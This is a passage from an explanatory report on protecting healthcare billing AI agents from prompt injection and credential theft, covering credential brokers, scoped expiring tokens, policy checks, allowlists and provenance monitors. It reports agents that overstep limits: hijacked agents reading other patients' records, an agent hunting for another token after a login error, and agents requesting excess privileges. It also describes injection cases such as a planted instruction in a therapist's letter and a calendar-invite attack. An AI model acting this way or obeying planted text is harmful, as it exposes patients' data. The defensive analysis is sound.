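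OpenAI's *Shell* describes a hosted environment in which the model sees a placeholder such as "$API_KEY", and a separate program substitutes the real value only for approved web domains. OpenAI's sample code sends a dummy key to a public test site that returns the headers it receives. The company says real values never appear in the model's context, so something must remove the key from the site's reply, but the guide doesn't explain how.

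Docker offers a similar proxy for agents that run in its sandboxes. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes another from the cloud company Vercel, whose firewall adds credentials as requests leave the sandbox.

OpenClaw, the framework that Maiti's nine agents used, also has a broker, but it is off by default. OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* openly describes the broker's limits. Each secret works only with the exact hosts that an administrator lists for it, but a request that contains no secret can go anywhere unless the administrator also sets up an allowlist. Without an allowlist, a hijacked agent could send patient records to an attacker even if the key stayed safe. The allowlist restricts only programs that follow the proxy settings, and an approved site could still include the key in its reply.

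A clinic shouldn't assume that its vendor uses any of these. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, found that developers still handle agents' secrets without standard practices.

### Filling in the login form

Payer portals take a username and password through a web form, so a broker for portals has to fill in the form itself. 1Password launched a feature that does this in October 2025 with Browserbase, a company that runs cloud browsers for agents. Wang (2025) writes in *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* that the feature's main principle is to keep raw credentials out of the model's context.

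1Password has since described in detail a version for Claude. The agent requests a login to the portal, and an employee approves the request in the 1Password app. 1Password checks that the page matches the website saved with that login. The agent then stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the password, adds a one-time code if it has one, and submits the form. If the submission fails, 1Password clears the fields before the agent reads the page again.

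This would have stopped the theft in which the therapist's letter sent the agent to a copy of the insurer's login page. However convincing the page looked to the model, 1Password wouldn't have filled in the password, because the page's address didn't match the saved one.

The need for approval is a problem for agents that work unattended. In the Claude version, 1Password discards the approved login when the session ends or after nine hours at most. An agent that followed Ms. Rowe's request for a week would need an employee to approve its access repeatedly. The Browserbase version, which 1Password labels early access, requires approval each time it fills in a form. Codes sent by email or text are also a problem, because an employee or the agent still has to read them.

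Browserbase's *Payer portal automation across hundreds of payers* describes a way to keep passwords out of unattended runs. An employee logs in once, and Browserbase saves the session so later runs can start logged in. If a portal requires a code at every login, an employee handles that step. Browserbase says that unattended runs never touch the credentials. That is true of the password, but the saved session is also a credential, and a thief could copy it.

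### What remains exposed in the browser

After login, the agent can do whatever the account permits in the portal. 1Password lists this as an accepted risk and leaves the agent's behavior there to the agent product's own safeguards. Even a perfectly protected login would do nothing to stop the line in the therapist's letter that asked for twelve other patients' notes.

An agent may also be able to copy the session cookie if it can run code in the browser or open the browser's files. An agent that only clicks and types on the page usually can't read the cookie.

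The login page receives the real password as well. If an attacker has altered the insurer's own page, a script there can read what 1Password types, just as it could read what an employee types. Matching the web address doesn't prevent this, because the address is correct.

Recordings of an agent's sessions are a separate risk. According to Browserbase's *Secure credentials for AI agents*, filled-in credentials don't appear in the company's logs. But Browserbase also offers session replays, which, like Silna's videos, could show every patient record the agent opened after logging in.

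The password manager can also become a target if the agent can operate it. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* (2026) describes attacks that the security company Zenity developed against Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. An instruction planted in a calendar invitation, for example, could make the agent misuse the password manager to steal stored logins or take over the user's account. Perplexity fixed the underlying problem in its browser before Zenity published the attacks.

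In 1Password's *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*, Hall and Sen (2026) explain that if an employee leaves the extension unlocked in a browser that an agent controls, the agent may be able to open the 1Password website, sign in automatically and view the saved items. They recommend turning off automatic sign-in and locking the extension when browsing untrusted content. In the version for Claude, 1Password removes its buttons and suggestions from any tab the agent is controlling. A clinic that simply installs a password manager in its agent's browser doesn't get that protection.

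### The Corvic study

The most detailed recent test of a broker comes from a company that sells one. In Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, employees of Corvic AI examine the company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. They first divide credential exposure into five stages, shown here with examples from Ms. Rowe's clinic:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
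|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Someone puts a reusable secret in a prompt, file or tool setting | A clerk pastes the portal password into the agent's instructions |
| Propagation | Software copies the secret into logs, memory or generated code | The saved transcript contains the password |
| Trigger | Hostile text or a model error leads to disclosure or misuse | The therapist's letter tells the agent to send the password |
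| Execution | The credential authorizes reading, changing or deleting data | An attacker opens patients' requests at the insurer |
| Persistence | The credential keeps working outside the agent | The attacker logs in again weeks later |

A broker can eliminate the first two stages, because a secret that never enters the agent's environment can't spread from there. But Kenney and colleagues argue that keeping the secret in a vault doesn't deal with the last two. An agent with no password can still carry out harmful operations its connection allows.

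They ran two experiments on September 27, 2026, inside the sandbox where Corvic's agents execute code. In each, they gave the code access to one connection and then looked for ways to find or misuse that connection's key. One connection was to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the other was to GitHub.

The GitHub experiment showed that the broker could work. The code requested the account's identity from GitHub without supplying a key, and when it checked the request before sending it, it found no key there. GitHub still returned the identity, so the vault must have added the key on the way.

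The researchers also searched the sandbox's 20 environment variables and 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, and found no secrets. They sent requests to three sites that repeat back what they receive, and none returned a key. OpenAI's interface rejected a request for lack of a login even while the GitHub connection was active, which suggests that the vault hadn't sent GitHub's key there. Two internal addresses where cloud software can often get credentials didn't respond.

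All 16 probes met the expectations the researchers had set in advance, even though the FRED connection didn't work. FRED requires its key in the web address, but the vault was set to send it in a header, so FRED returned a missing-key error. The researchers scored this separately as a functional failure because no key leaked and nobody gained access.

For a clinic, this is a fairly good way for a connection to fail, since the request stops and someone can fix the setting. It also makes the FRED experiment slightly weaker evidence, because FRED would have given the same reply if the vault had sent no key at all. Only the GitHub experiment shows that the vault could use a key while hiding it.

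Sixteen probes that a company ran on its own product in a single day can check whether the protection works, but they can't measure how often it would fail. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge this and list important cases they didn't test, including redirects, browser tools and an approved site controlled by an attacker. The lack of browser tests matters most for agents that use payer portals.

Kenney and colleagues also ran no prompt injection benchmark. The probes looked for keys and tried wrong destinations, but did not include planted documents designed to make a model misuse the connection. They call such a benchmark the most valuable next step.

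In its place, they give their own judgment of eight threats before and after adding the vault. Each score multiplies likelihood by impact, both rated from 1 to 5:

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through outside material | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
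| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

The scores rank the threats but don't measure them, so a fall from 25 to 12 doesn't mean that the vault halves the danger from injection. The pattern is still informative, especially because the people who gave the scores have a reason to favor the product. Scores fall most for threats in which someone obtains the key. They fall least for connections with too many permissions, because the vault doesn't change what a key can do.

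A broker also puts many secrets in one place, as Silna's store of logins does. Kenney and colleagues cite the example of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications. In June 2024, the company disclosed that someone had gained unauthorized access to secrets stored on its platform and advised affected users to replace their credentials.

### The sidecar proxy

The broker Maiti designed for the nine agents is a sidecar, a small helper container that runs next to each agent's own container. It adds keys to requests and limits how often the agent can call a service, where requests can go and how large they can be.

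If the company had built this before its audit, the agents wouldn't have needed the 12 keys the audit found in one agent's shell file. Maiti says the design eliminates this entire class of exposure. That is plausible for the agent's own container, but the paper has little evidence of how the proxy performs in use.

The paper's comparison of successive versions lists the sidecar only under the final one, which the text calls the "current migration target", although the abstract describes an architecture "developed and deployed" for the nine agents. The latest machine image, dated March 9, 2026, still stored credentials in files with restricted permissions. The company had some of the other protections in place, including written rules for the agents about untrusted text.

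The timeline is also unclear. Maiti reports on a 90-day deployment, but the three machine images date from February 3 to March 9, a span of 34 days. The paper reports no test in which someone attacked the agents both before and after the company added the sidecar.

Maiti matches the design's defenses to the eleven cases in *Agents of Chaos*, the experiment in which an agent gave a stranger the details of 124 emails. Maiti argues that these defenses should work, but no one reran the attacks to test them. Maiti doesn't list the sidecar as a defense in any of the eleven cases, which makes sense for the email case because it involved no stolen key.

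### Other measured results

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) compared a prototype broker with two setups that gave the agent its keys directly. When a prompt asked for the key to a web service, both direct setups revealed it every time and the broker never did. The reported margins of error imply about 100 trials of each scenario. All three systems completed every legitimate task. In a separate speed test, the broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, too little for a clinic to notice.

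The researchers also tried to make the agent use its key for something outside its task, such as contacting the wrong host, but this failed on every system. CapSeal may well prevent such misuse, since it can restrict a request to one address and a fixed format, but this test couldn't show that because the attacks also failed on the unprotected setups. The experiment is good evidence that a broker keeps keys secret, but it provides little evidence about whether a broker stops a hijacked agent from misusing them.

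Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, examined what an agent could do once an attacker fully controlled it. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, but they tested a separate program of about 160 lines. Their broker gives each agent a token that covers only its assigned task and works only for that agent. It rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens in their tests. A stolen token worked if the thief could also impersonate its agent, so the broker depends on reliable identity checks.

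The researchers then simulated 2,000 cases in which an agent handed part of its work to a helper agent and an attacker took over the helper. With an ordinary shared token, the attacker could perform all 8,100 actions possible in the simulated system, while the broker limited the attacker to the actions the helper's task required, an average of 1.5. The average is this low because the researchers defined each task narrowly. A real billing task may need dozens of permissions, so the result doesn't predict how much a clinic would gain.

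The simulation shows the value of limiting the token as well as hiding it. A login that opened only Ms. Rowe's chart would have kept the agent out of the twelve other patients' notes, even if the model had known the password.

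## Narrowing what each login opens and how long it works

Hiding a login's password behind a broker doesn't change which records the login opens. The damage from a hijacked agent also depends on how many records the login reaches, how fast the agent can read them and how long its access lasts. Clinics can reduce all three, although many payer portals give them few settings to do it.

### Estimating how many records could leak

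Suppose a fictional billing company runs agents for eight medical practices, each with 10,000 patients. Let R be the number of records a login can reach, r the number the agent reads per hour, and t the number of hours until its access ends. The number of records exposed, E, is then

E = min(R, r × t)

The agent can't leak more records than the login opens, or more than it has had time to read.

| Arrangement | R | r | t | E |
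|---|---|---|---|---|
| One login shared across all eight practices | 80,000 | 2,000 | 40 or more | 80,000 |
| A login for one practice | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 or more | 10,000 |
| Shared login, 40 lookups an hour, detection after six hours | 80,000 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| A token for one case | 1 | any | any | 1 |

If planted text hijacks the agent with the shared login at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the agent could read every record by 10 a.m. on Sunday.

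A login restricted to one practice caps the loss at 10,000 records, however long the attack lasts. The limit on lookups keeps the loss much smaller, but only because someone notices the attack after six hours. If nobody noticed for 30 days, the same limit would let an attacker take 28,800 records.

The limit has to be based on the number of patients, not requests, because a single request can return thousands of records, as in the Salesloft Drift theft. It also has to apply to all the company's logins combined. If each login had its own limit of 40 patients an hour, an agent with access to ten pooled logins could read 2,400 patients' records in six hours.

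A limit of 40 lookups an hour might be too low for a large practice. At the American Medical Association survey's average of 40 authorization requests per physician per week, 40 physicians would make 1,600 requests, or 40 an hour over a 40-hour week. That would leave no lookups for status checks or claims.

The figure of 1 in the last row holds only if the agent can't choose the case. Suppose the agent requests a token for each patient and the issuing software grants every request. An attacker could plant a line instructing the agent to request a token for the first patient on the list, read the record, and repeat for the next. Each token would still open only one record, but R would be 80,000 again. The work queue, the ordinary software that assigns cases, must therefore control which tokens the agent gets.

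The formula covers only reading. An agent that can write may need just one action to replace a practice's bank details.

### A separate account for each agent

Many agents work under an employee's name. *Hospital AI Agents Are Logging In as Doctors* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 35% of the organizations in Imprivata's survey ran agents in clinical work under clinicians' identities, 46% used a mix of those identities and service accounts, and 16% used service accounts alone. These figures don't show how billing departments set up their agents.

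An agent that uses a doctor's login can open whatever the doctor can. If the agent has its own account, the clinic can remove permissions the agent doesn't need, tell the agent's actions apart from the doctor's, and disable the account without locking the doctor out.

A new account doesn't reduce exposure by itself, because one with the office manager's role opens everything the office manager's login does. Pooled logins like Silna's also remove much of the benefit, because the portal's log can't show which agent acted. To find out, someone has to compare the log with the company's own record of who had each login.

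### Separate logins for reading and writing

Ms. Rowe's agent reads for most of the week and writes for only a few minutes. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. The clinic could give the agent one portal login that can only view requests and a second login to submit them. An attacker who hijacked the agent during a status check then couldn't change the clinic's bank details.

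This protection disappears if one agent holds both logins, because an attacker can plant text instructing it to use the login with write access. It would be safer for the agent to pass a finished form with fixed fields to a separate program that submits requests but never opens faxes or letters. A free-text field could still contain malicious instructions, so an ordinary program that only copies the fields is a better choice than a second language model.

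In an example from software development, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) considers an agent that summarizes the open issues in one GitHub project, which takes two read-only tools. With a common type of GitHub token, the agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project its user can access. In 2025, the security company Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction in a public project could make an agent with this access read its user's private projects and publish them. A token that could only read the one project would have prevented this.

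Write permissions can also be too broad. A portal role for submitting requests may let an agent cancel them or edit the clinic's fax number, much as PocketOS's token for managing web domains could be used to delete storage.

### Limits by practice and by patient

The billing company can limit each login to one practice by opening a separate, ordinary portal account for each of its eight clients. Silna started with a similar arrangement. This helps less with a large hospital group that registers all its doctors under one portal account, because a single login still gives access to every patient's records.

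Limits by patient need finer control than most portal passwords offer. Health record systems can provide it through scopes, the lists of operations and records that a token permits. Health Gorilla's *Scopes and Access*, documentation from a health data company, gives examples for FHIR interfaces:

- `patient/*.read` lets software read everything in one patient's record.
- `user/Patient.read` covers the basic details of all patients, within what the current user may see.
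- `system/Observation.write` lets software write observations, such as test results, without acting for a particular user.

*SMART App Launch*, from HL7, the organization that maintains FHIR, describes how an app with a user present can have that user select one patient when the app starts. It also defines the `offline_access` scope, which gives the app a refresh token that keeps working after the user has gone. A clinic that grants this scope might restrict an agent to Ms. Rowe's record but leave the agent with access to it long after her case ended.

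An agent that works overnight has no user to select the patient, so it normally needs a different part of the standard.

### Tokens that expire after five minutes

SMART Backend Services is the part of HL7's *SMART App Launch* for software that runs without a person approving its access each time. For Ms. Rowe's clinic, it would work like this:

1. The clinic registers the agent's software with the health record system, along with a public key, and approves the kinds of data it may use.
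2. When the software needs access, it signs a one-time statement with its private key and asks for a token with particular scopes.
3. The record system checks the signature and confirms that the scopes fall within what the clinic approved.
4. It issues a token that should last no more than 300 seconds and should cover only the resources requested. It shouldn't issue a refresh token.

These tokens usually carry `system` scopes. For example, a token with the scope `system/Observation.rs` can read every observation that the hospital approved for this software, which may cover all its patients. If a record system supports this method, for instance to meet US certification rules, HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* requires it to support `system` scopes. HL7 also allows `patient` scopes here, but the hospital and the developer have to arrange separately how the server learns which patient applies.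 A hospital shouldn't assume that its record system can issue one-patient tokens to an unattended agent.

The five-minute limit mainly helps when a token is stolen. At 2,000 records an hour, a thief with a copied token could read about 167 records before it expired. A hijacked agent can read far more, because the standard lets the software request new tokens as needed. In that case, t is the time until someone stops the agent or cancels its registration.

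### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Clinics may also be able to use token exchange, an extension of the OAuth standard that many web services use to issue tokens. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) specifies how software can trade one token for another, including one with narrower access. The clinic's work queue could hold a broad token, exchange it for one that opens only Ms. Rowe's record, and give the agent the narrow token.

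The specification leaves most of the limits to whoever runs the server. It makes the requested scope optional and only recommends stating a token's lifetime. It sets no maximum lifetime, and the tokens in its examples last one minute and one hour. The exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so if the agent still holds the broad token, the narrow one adds no protection. Jones and colleagues also warn that if the server doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

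Token exchange can record who is acting for whom through delegation, in which the token names Ms. Rowe's doctor and identifies the agent as the one acting. The log can then show both, whereas under impersonation the record system treats the agent as the doctor. However, in the April draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) points out that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person across different kinds of token.

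### Tying a token to its holder

SMART Backend Services issues bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) describes demonstrating proof of possession (DPoP), a method that makes a copied token useless by itself.

The agent's software creates a public key and a private key, and the server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the software sends a new proof signed with the private key. The proof includes the time, the web address and a fingerprint of the token. The server refuses any request without a valid proof, and should accept each proof for only seconds or minutes. A thief who found the token in a log would also need the private key to use it.

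DPoP does much less against a hijacked agent. Fett and colleagues warn that an attacker who can run code inside the client software can create valid proofs while the software is online, even if the key can't leave protected hardware. The same reasoning applies to an agent that follows a planted instruction, because the agent sends its requests through the clinic's own software, which signs them as usual.

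| Method | Lifetime | Limit on scope | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART Backend Services | Should not exceed five minutes | What the record system approved in advance, often for all patients | Request another token |
| Token exchange | No maximum in the standard | Whatever the issuing server decides | Use the original token, if it has it |
| DPoP | Seconds or minutes for each proof; no set limit for the token | None of its own | Send requests with valid proofs |

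### Access that outlived its reason in Ontario

Access can also stay open because nobody remembers it. The Otter meeting agent that recorded physicians in Ontario used an invitation that should have ended 15 months earlier.

According to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a physician left a hospital in June 2023, but the organizer of a recurring meeting about liver patients never removed him from the invitation. He had joined the meeting with his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy. In September 2024 he installed Otter on his own device, and on September 23 the tool found the meeting in his personal calendar and joined it.

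Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* explains that a hospital deactivated a departing worker's hospital email account, but this had no effect on an invitation to his personal address. A clinic that retires a billing agent could make the same mistake by closing the agent's main account but leaving a saved browser session or a portal user under a contractor's email address.

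The hospital couldn't fully undo the disclosure. Of the 65 people on the recipient list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted the email or never received it, and the other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The hospital told the former physician to ask Otter to delete the recording, but he didn't respond.

The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario recommended an audit of how the hospital ends access when people leave, including access to calendar invitations. It also recommended that hosts admit each participant from a virtual lobby whenever a meeting covers patient information. The lobby doesn't depend on an up-to-date invitation list, because the host must approve each person who tries to join.

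### Opening access for one case

A clinic can apply the same idea to agents by giving them no access until they have a case to work on. Bettelheim reports that Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, wants health systems to build a "moat of credentials" that lets an agent do a task only for a specified time. Auth0 sells login software, and its marketing document *Securing AI Agents in Healthcare and Life Sciences* describes a pharmacy agent that can open only the records of the patient in its current session. Neither source gives test results.

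For Ms. Rowe's MRI, the process could go like this:

1. Her doctor orders the scan, and the ordering system adds a case to the work queue with her patient number and her insurer.
2. The queue asks the record system for a token that opens only her record, and starts an agent with it.
3. The agent gathers the notes and fills in the request. It has no way to ask for another patient's token.
4. The queue cancels the token when that step ends. It issues a new one if the insurer asks for more information.

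If the therapist's letter contained an instruction to fetch the notes of twelve other patients and this agent tried to follow it, the record system would block the request. The agent would also have no access during the days of waiting.

The queue should end the model's session when it cancels the token, because what the model has already read stays in the session. An agent that moved on to the next patient in the same session could still put Ms. Rowe's notes in that patient's request.

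The attacker would next target the queue. An agent that can create orders can open a case for any patient. If the clinic's software opens a case whenever a fax arrives, an attacker who knows a patient's name can get that patient's record opened by sending a fax. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) raises a related problem with systems that work out the necessary access from a written request, since a manipulated request may call for more access than the user intended. The queue should therefore take the patient number from the doctor's order, not from a letter or the agent's own summary.

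Some billing work doesn't fit this pattern. One remittance advice may list payments for dozens of patients, so an agent entering those payments needs access to all of their accounts.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to handle needs that weren't apparent from the queue. The agent starts with a few permissions and can borrow others from an issuer it doesn't control, up to a limit set by the owner. In their example, it can borrow a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. Each permission uses up a budget while the agent holds it, and repeated requests increase the amount used.

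In a simulated attack, a coding agent requested access to one private project per minute. It got eight projects, but its remaining budget was too small for the ninth. The owner received a single alert that eventually covered 22 projects. About ten minutes after the ninth request, the budget ran out and the issuer withdrew all eight permissions. The simulation used illustrative numbers and no real model. The researchers note that a disclosure can happen in seconds. In a clinic, a similar agent could have leaked eight patients' records before the budget ran out.

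In the simulation, the agent was kept from publishing the projects by a separate rule, which forbids any session from combining untrusted text, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The rule would be hard to apply to prior authorization because the agent has to do all three when it reads a faxed letter, opens a patient's chart and sends records to an insurer. The clinic would have to approve an exception for each submission, or have a trusted program pass checked material to a separate session.

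### Portals with a password and a few roles

Suppose Ms. Rowe's insurer offers only a password, a second factor and two roles, "staff" and "administrator". The clinic can't set scopes or token lifetimes there, so R is the number of patients the chosen role gives access to. The clinic can still choose the staff role, ask the insurer for a separate login for each practice, and reduce r and t with its own software.

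To limit how long a login works, the clinic could control the one-time codes. Its broker would store the secret that generates them and release a code only when the queue has an open case with the insurer. Between cases, the agent couldn't log in even if it had the password. This works only if the agent's software logs out after each task and the portal asks for a code at every login, rather than, for example, remembering the browser for 30 days. While logged in, a hijacked agent could still look up any patient its role gives it access to.

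The clinic can limit how fast the agent reads patient records by routing its portal traffic through software that counts patients and stops at 40 an hour. An outsider who stole the password could bypass this software and read records as fast as the portal allowed, so the limit depends on the broker that holds the password keeping it secret.

The counting software also has to identify what the agent is doing. A browser agent works through clicks and keystrokes, which reveal little by themselves. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ceLLMate that applies rules to the web requests those clicks produce. A request to open a chart may contain the patient's number, which software can compare with the current case. But ceLLMate relies on information from the website's developers, so insurers might have to supply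 it for their own sites.

If the staff role in an insurer's portal can both submit requests and edit bank details, the clinic can't separate those permissions itself. It can ask the insurer to add a narrower role, or have an employee submit the requests and give the agent no login to that portal.

### What tighter limits cost

Narrower logins would give the billing company many more accounts to manage. With a dozen insurers, shared access takes 12 logins. Giving each of eight practices its own would take 96, and splitting each of those into one login for reading and one for writing would take 192. Each login needs a password, often a second factor, and someone to close it when the work ends. A company that can't keep track of 192 logins may leave some open, as the Ontario hospital did with one invitation.

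Some tasks will also fail because the agent lacks a permission it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this with 100 test tasks from an invented company with six departments. A small language model read each task description and predicted which of 15 permissions the agent would need, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan compared granting only the predicted permissions with giving every agent all 15, and counted riskier permissions more heavily.

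Limits by department removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding the prediction for each task raised this to 84.4%, but 23% of tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. The 84.4% figure overstates the system's performance because it also counts the removal of necessary permissions, so a system that refused everything would score 100%.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 made the predictions, 11% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, compared with 21% for the smaller model alone. But Haiku granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the smaller model. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for practical use: fewer than 10% of tasks could lack a needed permission, and the share of correct grants, averaged across permissions, had to be at least 90%. Neither model met both conditions at any tested setting.

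Better predictions wouldn't solve all of this. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants, and Noyan attributes much of the remaining error to permissions that cover both safe and dangerous uses. A permission to read Ms. Rowe's chart would have the same fault if it covered both her knee X-ray and her psychiatric notes. Noyan also assumes the task description is honest, and warns that the model would grant too much if an attacker altered it.

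Billing tasks can change partway through, which makes it harder to predict what access they will need. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent's needs depend on a request in ordinary language, and a follow-up can change them. Ms. Rowe's insurer might ask about an injury that another hospital treated two years ago. A token for her recent knee records wouldn't open those older records, and the request would stall until someone extended the access.

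AI agents are bad at judging how much access they need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool was enough. Six agents chose a more powerful one in over 30% of cases, according to Parkinson and colleagues. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites evidence that leading models both withhold access that a task requires and grant access that it doesn't.

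Asking an employee to approve each extension may not help much. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But an employee who approves nearly everything may well approve a hijacked agent's request, especially if the agent wrote the explanation. Parkinson and colleagues suggest building the explanation from facts the issuer holds, such as the assigned task and the records requested. An employee would be unlikely to miss an alert that an agent working on one knee MRI has asked for twelve other patients' charts.

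A clinic can look for these problems before it blocks anything. Noyan describes an observe-only mode, which records the permissions the system would have refused but lets the agent continue. After a few weeks, the clinic could remove permissions that no MRI request had used and keep those the agent had needed to answer insurers' follow-up questions. The agent would keep its full access during the trial, so a hijacking could do as much damage as before.

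## Checking each action and destination outside the model

A narrow login limits which records an agent can open, but not what the agent does with them. A hijacked agent with a token for only Ms. Rowe's chart could still attach her psychiatric notes to a request about her knee. An agent with a portal login might change the clinic's bank details. A clinic can prevent some of this by having ordinary software inspect each action before it takes effect.

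### How a policy check decides

A policy check is a fixed rule that ordinary software outside the model uses to allow or refuse an action. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in CaMeL, a security system covered below. A short function receives the name of the tool the agent is trying to use, the values for that tool, and a record of where each value came from. It returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

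A developer could give this decision to a second model instead, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorized actions still allows 1% of them, which an attacker can exploit.

The rules have to fit the task. In prior authorization, the clinic's work queue already records the patient, the insurer and the procedure, so software can fill in a standard set of rules for each case. For Ms. Rowe's MRI, they might be:

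1. The request must go to the web address on file for her insurer.
2. The member number on the form must match the patient in the work queue.
3. Every attachment must come from that patient's chart.
4. The agent may fill in and submit one authorization request. The software refuses everything else, including any change to bank details, contact details or portal users.

The table applies these rules to an honest request and to one from an agent that obeyed the line about twelve other patients.

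| Rule | Honest request | Hijacked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Portal | Her insurer's address: pass | Her insurer's address: pass |
| 2. Patient | Ms. Rowe's number: pass | Ms. Rowe's number: pass |
| 3. Attachments | Visit note, X-ray report and therapist's letter, all from her chart: pass | The same three files, plus notes from twelve other charts: fail |
| 4. Action | Submit one request: pass | Submit one request: pass |
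| Decision | Allow | Deny, because twelve files belong to other patients |

The hijacked request passes three of the four rules, so without the check on attachments, the software would have let the notes through. The software also has to look up each file's owner in the health record rather than rely on the agent's description, because a hijacked agent could label all fifteen files as Ms. Rowe's.

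Rule 3 doesn't prevent the agent from typing another patient's diagnosis into a free-text answer, and none of the rules can check whether a clinical answer is true.

The clinic also has to decide what happens after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents look for another way to proceed when someone denies a request. The agent at PocketOS similarly looked for another token after a login error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sensible limit. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

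### Following data into new files

Rule 3 is easy to apply when an attachment is a file already in the chart. But an agent may merge many pages into a new PDF, and the health record lists no owner for that file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from accounting. A user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem.

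Their solution is a monitor that records the origins of every file. If an agent makes a new file z′ after reading inputs z₁ to zₖ, the recorded origins L of the new file include the origins of all the inputs:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

A PDF that the agent made from Ms. Rowe's X-ray report and another patient's note would therefore count as containing both patients' data, even if the agent had copied only one line of the note. This is deliberately cautious. If the record of where the data came from is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", and the software blocked those actions too in the tested setup.

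Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on agents using two small open models, with 120 attacks on each. The monitor reduced the number of runs in which the agent carried out harmful actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks with the monitor in place.

The monitor depends on a full record of the agent's activity. In a separate test, it caught 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps. With part of the record removed, it caught 64%, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77% because the software blocked so many actions it couldn't assess. A clinic could easily have such gaps if its health record, browser and fax tool come from different vendors. The attacks came from only 24 scripted templates, so these rates may not hold for an attacker who studies the monitor.

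### What an allowlist misses

An allowlist is simpler than a policy check because it depends only on where data is going. Maiti's design gives each type of agent its own list. Software development agents can reach their model provider, GitHub and a project management service. Operations agents can reach the model provider, Slack and Telegram.

A list of allowed destinations stops the simplest leak, in which a planted instruction tells the agent to send records to an attacker's server. Silna's domain lock does the same in the browser. But allowing a service allows every account on it. Anyone can open a Telegram account, so a hijacked operations agent might be able to send records to an attacker's account through an address the network allows.

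| Where the hijacked agent sends records | What the allowlist does | What else could stop the leak |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown web server | Blocks it | Nothing else needed |
| The insurer's portal, in the wrong patient's request | Allows it | Checking whose chart each attachment comes from |
| A permitted email, chat or fax service | Allows it | A list of approved recipients that the agent can't edit |
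| A permitted domain that has changed hands, as in ForcedLeak | Allows it | Regularly removing destinations that nobody uses |

The recipient list has to be separate from the clinic's ordinary contact records. Otherwise, an agent that can edit a referring doctor's fax number could approve its own destination.

In one *Agents of Chaos* case, an impostor got an agent to send a libelous message to its whole mailing list. Maiti argues that an allowlist would have prevented this by blocking the agent from reaching a mail server. That works only for agents that don't need email. The lists also take work to maintain, because large web services often change their network addresses and developers sometimes need temporary exceptions. Like the sidecar proxy, the per-agent allowlist is part of the system the company was still moving to, and Maiti doesn't report how many leaks it stops.

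### Fixing the plan before the agent reads the letter

Policy checks and allowlists stop some of the harmful actions that a hijacked agent attempts. Another approach is to make the plan before any outside text can influence it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that plans and one that reads. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, turned this idea into a working system and added policy checks. For Ms. Rowe's MRI, it would work like this:

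1. The planning model reads the clinic's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no outside documents. It writes a short program that opens her chart, finds out how many therapy sessions she has had, fills in the form and submits it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When it needs the number of sessions, it gives the therapist's letter to the reading model, which has no tools.
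3. The reading model answers "eight". The software stores this answer with a label showing that it came from the letter, and the planning model never sees it.
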